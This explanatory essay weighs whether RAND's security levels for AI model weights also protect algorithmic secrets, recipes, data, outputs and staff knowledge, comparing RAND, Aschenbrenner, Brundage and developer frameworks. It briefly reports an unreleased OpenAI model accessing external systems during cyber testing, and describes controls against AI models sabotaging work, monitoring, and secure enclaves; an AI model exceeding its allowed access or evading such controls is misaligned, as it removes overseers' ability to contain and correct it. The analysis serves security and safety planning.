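# Do security levels built for AI model weights protect algorithmic secrets and other assets?

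## Security levels for model weights, and what else an AI developer holds

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for AI security. Its five levels range from protecting the weights against a lone amateur to protecting them against the top-priority operations of the strongest states.

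An AI developer holds many assets besides model weights. Even if no copy of the weights ever got out, an outsider might still take other assets that would help it build a comparable model.

The concern here is confidentiality, which means protecting information from theft, leakage and exfiltration (moving it out of an organisation without authorization). Sabotage, such as tampering with a model or its training data, is a different problem.

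### What each step of development leaves behind

Modern AI depends on computing power (compute), data and algorithms. Better algorithms make the same compute go further. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the developer's effective compute. Developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

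Developers and data workers begin by gathering examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and balancing topics and sources. This gives them a dataset, filtering methods, and a sense of which filters helped. Much of the raw text is public, but developers usually don't disclose how they chose what to remove.

In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. A training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights called checkpoints, a term that also covers finished versions the company never releases. The run also depends on training code and on a recipe: the architecture (the layout of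 the network), the settings of the training algorithm, the mix of data, and the techniques that keep such a large run stable.

Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training makes it useful. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They can check answers in mathematics and code automatically, so they build training environments, which are sets of tasks with built-in scoring. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Post-training leaves them with more checkpoints, the environments, the human feedback and another recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger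 models and more training.

Developers arrive at their final recipes through experiments, many of which fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, but said that this excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one ingredient to see what it contributed.) *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights study, cites that figure alongside an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the hardware serves many projects, but the gap suggests how much work can precede one successful run. Records of that work are also valuable, because a rival who read them would know which expensive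 ideas to skip.

A model's outputs can also carry its abilities out of the company. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Because distillation needs an existing teacher model, it can spread frontier abilities but cannot directly advance them. Companies also run some systems only internally, so outsiders never see the outputs.

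Finally, there is what the staff know. Some of it is in documents and some of it nobody has written down.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call much of this algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. An insight that its holder has not published is an algorithmic secret. Their examples include the transformer, which is the architecture behind most current models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. They count data-curation methods as insights, but not raw datasets or weights. RAND's 2024 study also left out training data, so neither work covers datasets themselves.

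Releases by developers that publish their work show that a model's weights are separable from the methods and infrastructure used to train it. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, along with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. Someone who took only the weights could have run and modified the model, but would have had to work out much of the method independently.

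### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND based its scale on attackers' capabilities, defining five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. The figures below are rough upper limits, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from the 2024 study.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Prior advantages | Matching level |
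|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | WSL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | WSL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | WSL3 |
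| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | WSL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | WSL5 |

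The strongest states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. They reserve OC5 for a handful of targets.

RAND first called the levels SL1 to SL5. They became weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The insight levels add measures to those in the weight levels and rely on compartmentalization, the division of information, people and systems so that no one person or breach can expose everything.

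Meeting a security level for model weights means that an attacker of the matching class would probably fail to steal them. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures such a defence would need. To compile these lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways of getting at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the relevant attack, and adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation.

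The benchmarks are cumulative:

- **WSL1** is ordinary good practice, with encrypted weights, access logs and multifactor authentication.
- **WSL2** confines weights to servers and bars them from laptops. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held them. This level does not yet address insiders.
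- **WSL3** does. Even authorized staff work through interfaces that make copying hard. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.
- **WSL4** moves the weights into physically separate set-ups whose hardware limits how fast data can leave, behind four independent layers of defence.
- **WSL5** keeps them, except for production use, on a network with no outside connection, behind eight layers.

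RAND does not present the lists as a standard or a compliance regime, and a company might reach the same protection by another route. Its claims also get weaker at the higher levels. A WSL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas a WSL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, and in 2024 RAND considered WSL5 out of reach. Its experts largely agreed on the first two benchmarks but were sharply divided on the last two. Some thought the WSL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed estimates with little direct testing behind them.

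### How the assets differ

RAND chose weights partly because it judged them easier to defend than the alternatives. The table shows how different the other assets are to guard. Its entries for experimental results and training environments are rough judgements, since neither RAND study gives sizes for them.

| Asset | Typical size | Where it sits | Who needs it | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
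| Weights and checkpoints | Around a terabyte or more | Servers, sometimes researchers' machines | Few need the file itself; many need to query the model | Chips to run the model, and its architecture |
| Training code and recipes | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code repositories, laptops, documents, chat | Research and engineering teams | Compute, data and skilled staff for a training run |
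| Experimental results, including failures | A few pages of findings; raw logs can be far larger | Experiment records, slides, chat | Researchers, and managers choosing what to try next | A research programme that the results can steer |
| Datasets and training environments | Terabytes for pre-training, usually much less for post-training | Data stores, suppliers' systems | Data and training teams, outside suppliers | A recipe and the compute to train |
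| Model outputs | From about 1,000 examples | Customers' machines, usage logs | Every user | A model to train on them |
| Knowledge in people's heads | No file | Current and former staff | Whoever does the work | A conversation or a hire, then the means to act on it |

Weights differ most from the other assets in the last column. RAND names only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights. One is compute to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The other is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. To use a stolen recipe, somebody has to train a model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the chips or engineers could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap.

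Several of RAND's stronger measures rely on the large size of model weights. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. One of RAND's WSL3 examples is a server that lets researchers run any code but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to copy out. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. A file ten times smaller would still take more than 28 years, but a 7,000-word description of a training recipe, at around 40 kilobytes of plain text, would take six minutes.

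The weight levels still help protect other assets. WSL1 already calls for access control on the codebase and the main data store. Software updates, encrypted laptops and staff screening protect whatever is on the company's network, including recipes. Securing the weights also protects some of the method, since a thief can work out certain algorithmic innovations from them. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a suitable weight level as the starting point for protecting insights.

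The measures that most distinguish the higher security levels for weights, such as central storage, narrow interfaces and caps on how many people have access, suit a single large object that few people need to handle. Recipes rarely stay in one place or with a few people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company where a researcher choosing training data asks a colleague how a new recipe depends on the data mix. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, including settings and supporting analysis, into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. An intruder who later gets into the laptop or any of those employees' accounts has the recipe without accessing the weights.

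## Arguments over which asset most needs protection

People who study AI security disagree about how much losing algorithmic secrets matters compared with losing the weights. Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different thieves. Those worried about terrorists think mainly about a finished model, while those worried about a rival superpower also think about the models it could build later.

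### RAND's case for starting with weights

RAND gave two reasons for limiting its 2024 study to weights, one about risk and one about feasibility. The risk argument is that weights are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, along with a rumour that GPT-4 had needed more than ten terabytes of training data. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to assemble the chips, data and algorithms needed to reproduce them, and can abuse the model immediately, without restrictions or monitoring.

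The feasibility argument for focusing on weights is that they are easier to secure than other assets. A model's architecture is far smaller than its weights, so an engineer can memorize it and leave with it. Many more people also need to know the architecture, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers making the model run efficiently. Few people need the weights file itself, so a company can put it behind an interface that resists copying. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the company never had exclusive control of it.

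RAND left the architecture, training data and source code out of its study, but it did not say that they matter less. It wrote that keeping them confidential "plays a crucial role" in security. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*), the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, said of the weights that the team had decided to "at least start there". Nevo named the codebase, algorithmic insights and training data as also worth securing.

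It makes sense to start with weights because they are easier to secure. A company with another million dollars to spend on security may well get more from a measure that works than from one that probably won't. But this doesn't show that the other assets need less protection. If the architecture is harder to secure, it is also more exposed, and a valuable asset that is badly exposed needs more protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

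The risk argument is stronger, but it applies more to some harms than others. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo answered that this matters if the worry is competition between countries, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo's main worry was misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

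### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ranked the assets in the opposite order in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do an AI researcher's job, could arrive by 2027.

A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have got a model that was soon out of date. But the leading companies were already working on the methods that AGI would depend on, and no one can take back a method once it has leaked. Aschenbrenner therefore concluded that algorithmic secrets need AGI-level security in place years before weights do. He still wanted companies to start on weight security immediately, because the necessary hardware and data-centre designs would take years to develop.

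Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He started from a trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four. The estimate therefore assumes that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, although he also expected extra gains from techniques that bring out abilities a model already has. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese companies' compute costs.

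Aschenbrenner also thought the secrets could be defended. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones in 2024, but probably only dozens at any one company needed the key implementation details of a particular breakthrough. The company could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which still keep their secrets even though insiders had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

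If 50 employees can read the weights, and each is 98% certain not to steal them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will, by a calculation Nevo applied to weights. The same calculation for 24 people who know a recipe gives a 38% chance of at least one leak. A company can reduce the risk to weights by taking away read access, but it can't withhold a method from engineers who have to understand it to use it.

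But the result depends heavily on how trustworthy each person is. If each person has a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, instead of 98%, the chance of a leak among 24 people drops to about 2%. The example of the trading firms suggests that a high figure is possible in some industries, but neither Nevo nor Aschenbrenner had measured it for AI companies. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent and leaves out hacking and careless talk.

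### How the predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's argument included several predictions with dates attached. The least accurate so far has been that the best proprietary models would get well ahead of open ones, and American companies well ahead of Chinese ones, because leading developers had stopped publishing their advances.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private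 ones, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

None of these gaps is close to what Aschenbrenner expected. In his trend, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms contributing equally. At that rate, a 93-day lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in effective compute, and a ten-month lag to about 7. Part of that difference would come from more chips rather than better methods. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

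Aschenbrenner predicted that the leaders would pull away unless their secrets leaked. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Such leaks could explain a narrow gap, but so could Chinese companies making their own discoveries, learning from published work, or training on American models' outputs.

Two retrospectives favour independent discovery as at least part of the explanation. Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, faulted Aschenbrenner for missing that China would innovate independently. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marked the prediction about open models as wrong, citing genuine architectural advances by DeepSeek. Both relied on Anthropic's Claude for much of the research, so they are more useful as summaries of public evidence than as independent investigations. The leak prediction is unresolved.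 In the comments on Harris's post, one reader argued that China had not carried out a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights or secrets, while another doubted that evidence of espionage would have come out by then.

Aschenbrenner also expected developers to hit a "data wall", at which scaling up existing methods would stop producing better models. Anyone without the secret methods for getting past it would be stuck. He named reinforcement learning as one likely way through, and it did become a major source of progress, but he seems to have greatly overestimated how long it would stay exclusive. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, that DeepSeek's R1 paper described an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated only a few months before.

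Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 still has a year left. His warning about poor security has held up better. In a March 2026 evaluation, Harris found that security was still roughly as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had described.

Regardless of these dates, nobody can take back a leaked method. But the record weakens the claim that secrets need protection years earlier than weights. That claim depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight's shelf life, which ends when a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it. If rivals typically catch up within a year, most secrets stolen in 2024 will be worth little by 2027. The case for very early protection then rests on a few unusually long-lived secrets, which are hard to identify in advance.

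A shorter lead could still be worth protecting. The two-year scorecard concludes that if people can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, secrecy delays access to the capability but doesn't prevent it. Aschenbrenner wanted a delay because he thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a headlong race. If secrecy can add a few months at most, it would improve safety much less than he hoped.

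### A usable model or the means to build more

In RAND's 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights and insights are valuable in different ways, and they don't rank one above the other. Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run or fine-tune the model without further research. A stolen insight gives what they call a generative advantage, because the thief can use it in successive models and adapt it to their own hardware. They conclude that some insights are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

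Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who stole the core technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful, though the theft would not have given them a model to deploy. The advantage would have compounded over generations of models.

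The history of the technique makes the example less persuasive. Researchers published the core method in 2017, five years before OpenAI described using it to make language models follow instructions. Someone who stole it in early 2017 would have had it for a few months before publication, when there were no large language models worth applying it to. The technique certainly led to further advances, but almost all of its value came after it was published.

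What a thief gains from a stolen insight also depends on having the compute, data and engineers to exploit it, so the damage is much harder to predict than the damage from stolen weights. The same document might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to one thief and nothing to another.

### Three thieves

A criminal group of the kind RAND places in OC3, with ten skilled people and up to $1 million, wants help with fraud or hacking. It gains most from weights, because it can remove the safeguards and use the model for those crimes. A recipe for training a frontier model is almost useless to it, except as something to sell, because it can't pay for the training run.

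However, the group may gain less from theft than one would think, because it can already download a very good model for free. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes that model as having 3 trillion parameters. On the estimates above, stealing a frontier model would put the group three to ten months ahead of what it could download. Running either model would take a lot of hardware. Just holding the 1.56-terabyte file of Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, would take twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Theft becomes much more attractive if the closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, which is the situation that most worried Nevo.

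A small state might have an intelligence service and a modest data centre but few people who have ever trained a large model. With stolen weights, it could use a frontier system for surveillance or weapons research without leaving records on an American company's servers. It could do little with a pre-training recipe, because pre-training requires a huge cluster.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some post-training methods, and techniques for getting more out of a finished model, are cheap enough for small teams to use on publicly available base models. K3.1 Pro, which Franzen reports is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, gives some idea of what post-training can do. By Raschka's figures, it was 64 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 days for K3. A small state with a stolen post-training recipe could apply it to the best open model available, and then again to that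 model's successor. Open weights therefore reduce the resources a thief needs to profit from stolen insights. Weights are probably still more valuable to a state that wants a particular capability soon, but the recipe would stay useful for longer.

A rival laboratory usually gains most from stealing algorithmic secrets, because it already has the chips, data and engineers to use them. It could use stolen training recipes and records of failed experiments in its next training run, where they would be hard to detect. A method that cut compute needs by a fifth would save $20 million on a $100 million run, and would save money again on the run after that. The laboratory could also study stolen weights or train its own models on their outputs, but selling the stolen model openly would risk exposure, and the model would be out of date within months.

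Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about Chinese laboratories backed by the state's intelligence services, while Nevo was mainly worried about people who would use a model to do harm. Each ranked first the asset that the thief they had in mind would want most. A company that expects both kinds of thief can't rely on either ranking alone.

### When AI does the research

A model that can do AI research would not fit this sorting, because its weights would be both immediately usable and a source of new insights. The theft of such a model is perhaps the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most. A rival that had been far behind could run many copies of the stolen model to automate its own research and eliminate the original developer's lead.

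This possibility motivates a third view, that developers should protect weights first and secrets soon afterwards. *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* imagines a future in which AI speeds up AI research tenfold. On this view, a developer at that point needs to secure its weights against the top-priority operations of the strongest states, roughly RAND's WSL5. It then quickly needs the same level of security for its algorithmic secrets, and against outsiders secretly using its models on the developer's own computers.

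Protecting algorithmic secrets becomes urgent because the developer is producing them much faster. On Aschenbrenner's trend, algorithmic progress improves efficiency by about 10% a month. If progress ran ten times faster, a month's work would improve efficiency by a factor of 2.6, so a leak of that work could reveal what used to take ten months to develop.

A developer following this plan needs to track the two kinds of security separately. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a 2025 project that set out a detailed scenario for AI development, split RAND's scale into one set of levels for weights and another for secrets before RAND did. RAND's 2026 version also lets a company choose a different level for each, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. But because the insight levels build on the weight levels, a company can't reach ISL4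 while leaving its weights at WSL2. Within RAND's framework, following Aschenbrenner's order would therefore mean securing both assets early.

Developers already seem to regard information about AI-assisted research as sensitive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that at least one leading developer isn't waiting for a tenfold speedup before guarding such knowledge, although it doesn't show how much the information was worth, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

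The strongest objection to the sequencing view is that it protects secrets too late. By the time AI is doing most of the research, years of earlier findings will have spread through former employees and old documents, and a company can't vet its staff or separate its teams quickly. "Tenfold" is also somewhat ambiguous. Ten times as much research labour would not mean ten times as much progress if chip shortages still held up experiments, and the deadline would then be less sharp. The plan also begins with a level of weight security that RAND considered out of reach in 2024, and if a developer can't achieve it on time, the order of the later steps matters less.

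I think the reply about lead times is the strongest of these, but it mostly supports starting early on protecting secrets. It doesn't show that secrets need the highest level of protection today.

### Brundage's case for letting most secrets go

Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that companies don't have to protect everything. He thinks weights are the realistic target because they are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which organisations use constantly but keep locked away. He is replying to the "security doomers" of his essay's title, who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

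Brundage suspects that protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can easily remember a secret, pass it on in a sentence or two, and take it with them when they change employers. He also argues that secrets are valuable only because they help people make better weights or use weights more effectively, which requires computing hardware that governments can control relatively well. In his view, it ultimately matters who has the most capable weights.

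That last step is incomplete, because protecting an American company's weights does not stop a rival from using the company's secrets to train better weights of its own. Brundage's argument holds for a criminal group or a small state, which lacks the hardware for a large training run. It holds for a well-equipped laboratory only if export controls or something similar keep the laboratory short of chips, and even then better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it has.

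Brundage reasonably replies that companies' leads are short. He wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, and most gaps measured in 2026 are also a matter of months. Sacrificing a lot to protect an idea that a competitor will soon discover makes little sense. Brundage accepts that some secrets are probably worth protecting for a while, so he and Aschenbrenner disagree partly about how many.

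The choice of which algorithmic secrets to protect should depend heavily on whether outsiders can work them out from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign. If it also works across many kinds of model, it is a much better candidate for expensive protection, even if it is only a few lines long.

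## What company frameworks, standards and laws say they cover

Most leading AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks contain most of what these companies publicly promise about security.

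The table below covers three companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds goals with target dates, last revised in October. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The table also includes those laws and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's top security level.

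"Controls" means the text contains a measure for keeping the asset confidential. "Named" means the text mentions the asset without such a measure, for example as something to protect from tampering or to redact from a public report. For staff knowledge, only measures that cover conversations or what staff do after they leave count as controls.

| Text | Weights and checkpoints | Methods and code | Experimental results | Datasets | Outputs, against distillation | What staff know |
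|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy and roadmap, 2026 | Controls | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, non-binding plans, October 2024 | Controls | Controls | Absent | Absent | Absent | Controls |
| Google, April 2026 | Controls | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Controls | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft of March 2026 | Controls | Lighter controls | Lighter controls | Lighter controls | Lighter controls | Lighter controls |
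| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Controls | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Controls | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Anthropic's 2024 plans, for instance, mention "high value IP", which might well include experimental results. An "absent" entry means only that the company has made no specific public commitment that outsiders could hold it to. The company may still protect the asset. Google says its security often exceeds what its framework recommends, and OpenAI runs a company-wide programme aligned with ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security.

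### Why company frameworks focus on weights

A frontier safety framework links a model's capabilities to safeguards. If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company secures that model. Training recipes don't go through these tests, so nothing in the process would prompt the company to secure them.

Google's reason for focusing on weights is much like RAND's: a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and use its most dangerous capabilities.

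Anthropic's policy sets out capability thresholds in a table, with recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the model's developer should be able to argue that neither use of its products nor "theft of model weights" makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Two higher thresholds cover models that could replace scarce weapons experts and models that could do the work of a large research team. For both, Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations on its own. For the weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3.

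The policy mentions training methods only in its rules on publication, which let Anthropic redact its public risk reports to protect "technical details of our models and training methodologies". It has no specific rule for protecting those methods from theft. The policy also requires that at least 200 employees receive each final risk report without redactions, and Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time staff. This makes it easier for employees to notice and challenge unsafe decisions, but it also exposes any sensitive details in those documents to more people.

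Google's framework adopts RAND's security levels as goals, but not the lists of measures that go with them. For models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends a new "Security Level 2+". It starts from RAND's second level and adds measures, such as background checks and insider-threat teams, against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Another added measure, reviewing training data for signs of tampering, protects the data's integrity but doesn't prevent someone from copying it.

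In its framework, Google recommends RAND's third security level for models that substantially speed up AI research. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the speedup to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Stolen weights would then be less useful to a thief, which Google considers a reason against security measures that would slow innovation a lot.

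This argument about weights is reasonable, but it also implies that the workflows are valuable. If a thief needs both the model and the system around it to speed up research, a company could protect itself by guarding either one, and the workflows would deserve their own security level, which the framework doesn't give them. Google acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's scale wasn't designed for this case, and says it uses it as the most useful reference available. For models that can fully automate a research team's work, Google recommends RAND's fourth level, provided that the whole industry adopts it.

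OpenAI names "model weights, training data, and customer data" as critical assets, whereas both RAND studies left out training data. But the measures OpenAI lists are mainly about weights. They include encryption, approval by several people, limits on how fast anyone can query unreleased models, and restrictions on what running models can send out. OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive. It also screens and trains its staff, which should help protect all its assets, but the security chapter doesn't mention training methods or research findings.

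OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities call for stronger security. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. For self-improvement, these are the only safeguards it triggers. What those controls cover is then especially important, because a company whose models are good at AI research will also produce more research worth stealing.

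### Compartmentalization for other purposes

Companies sometimes plan to divide up access to information for reasons other than secrecy. Anthropic recommends "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review" to stop AI models from sabotaging the company's work. At the threshold for automated research, it also recommends internal controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how staff use its models.

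These measures might protect research secrets as a side effect, but unevenly, because preventing sabotage is mainly a matter of controlling who can change something, not who can read it. Requiring two engineers to approve any change to the training code would make sabotage harder, but hundreds of other employees could still read and copy the code. Code review even requires more people to read it. Restricting access to a whole project protects against both sabotage and leaks, because people outside the project can neither change nor read its work.

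Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could well catch a researcher copying algorithmic secrets in bulk. But a complete record of how a company develops its models would also be unusually valuable to a thief, so whether it makes secrets safer depends on who can read it.

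Anthropic made its clearest commitment to protecting methods in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 security. The plans included several clearance levels and role-specific permissions for access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (settings chosen before training). The company also planned to monitor access to valuable intellectual property and to sweep its offices for listening devices, which would protect conversations. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the policy doesn't list these measures and allows the specifics to change.

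In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This change was significant for algorithmic secrets because an insider can remember them.

OpenAI has tightened security in its research systems for a different reason. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. Restricting network access also makes it harder for a thief to copy from a research system.

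### The draft SL5 standard

The draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is more ambitious. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's fifth level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which the group designed mainly for a company close to automating AI research.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect other critical assets as well as weights, including "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities". They also list a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation.

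The design's outer zone is a network with no external connections, where the company does all its development, training and internal work with the protected models. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", isolated areas within that network for any system that needs direct access to those models' weights.

The outer network would protect research quite well. All its equipment would sit in soundproofed rooms, ordinarily without windows, that follow an adapted version of US government rules for handling secret intelligence. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these rooms and requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Soundproofing does little for weights, which are too large to read aloud, but it protects conversations about new training methods.

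The strictest measures apply only to the enclaves. There, the company must test and sign all code before running it, keep the machines in shielded racks, and use hardware to cap how much data can leave. Researchers in the outer network can run experimental code that hasn't had full human review, as long as they confine it to restricted environments.

The inner defences depend closely on the size of the weights. For example, Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap on outgoing data assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where that isn't true, the company needs other controls. They also suggest ways to send out less data, such as having a model in the enclave send "high-level experiment plans" for less capable models to carry out in the outer network. In a company with automated research, those plans might be its most valuable insights.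 They would leave the most secure area by design, and their secrecy would then depend on the outer network.

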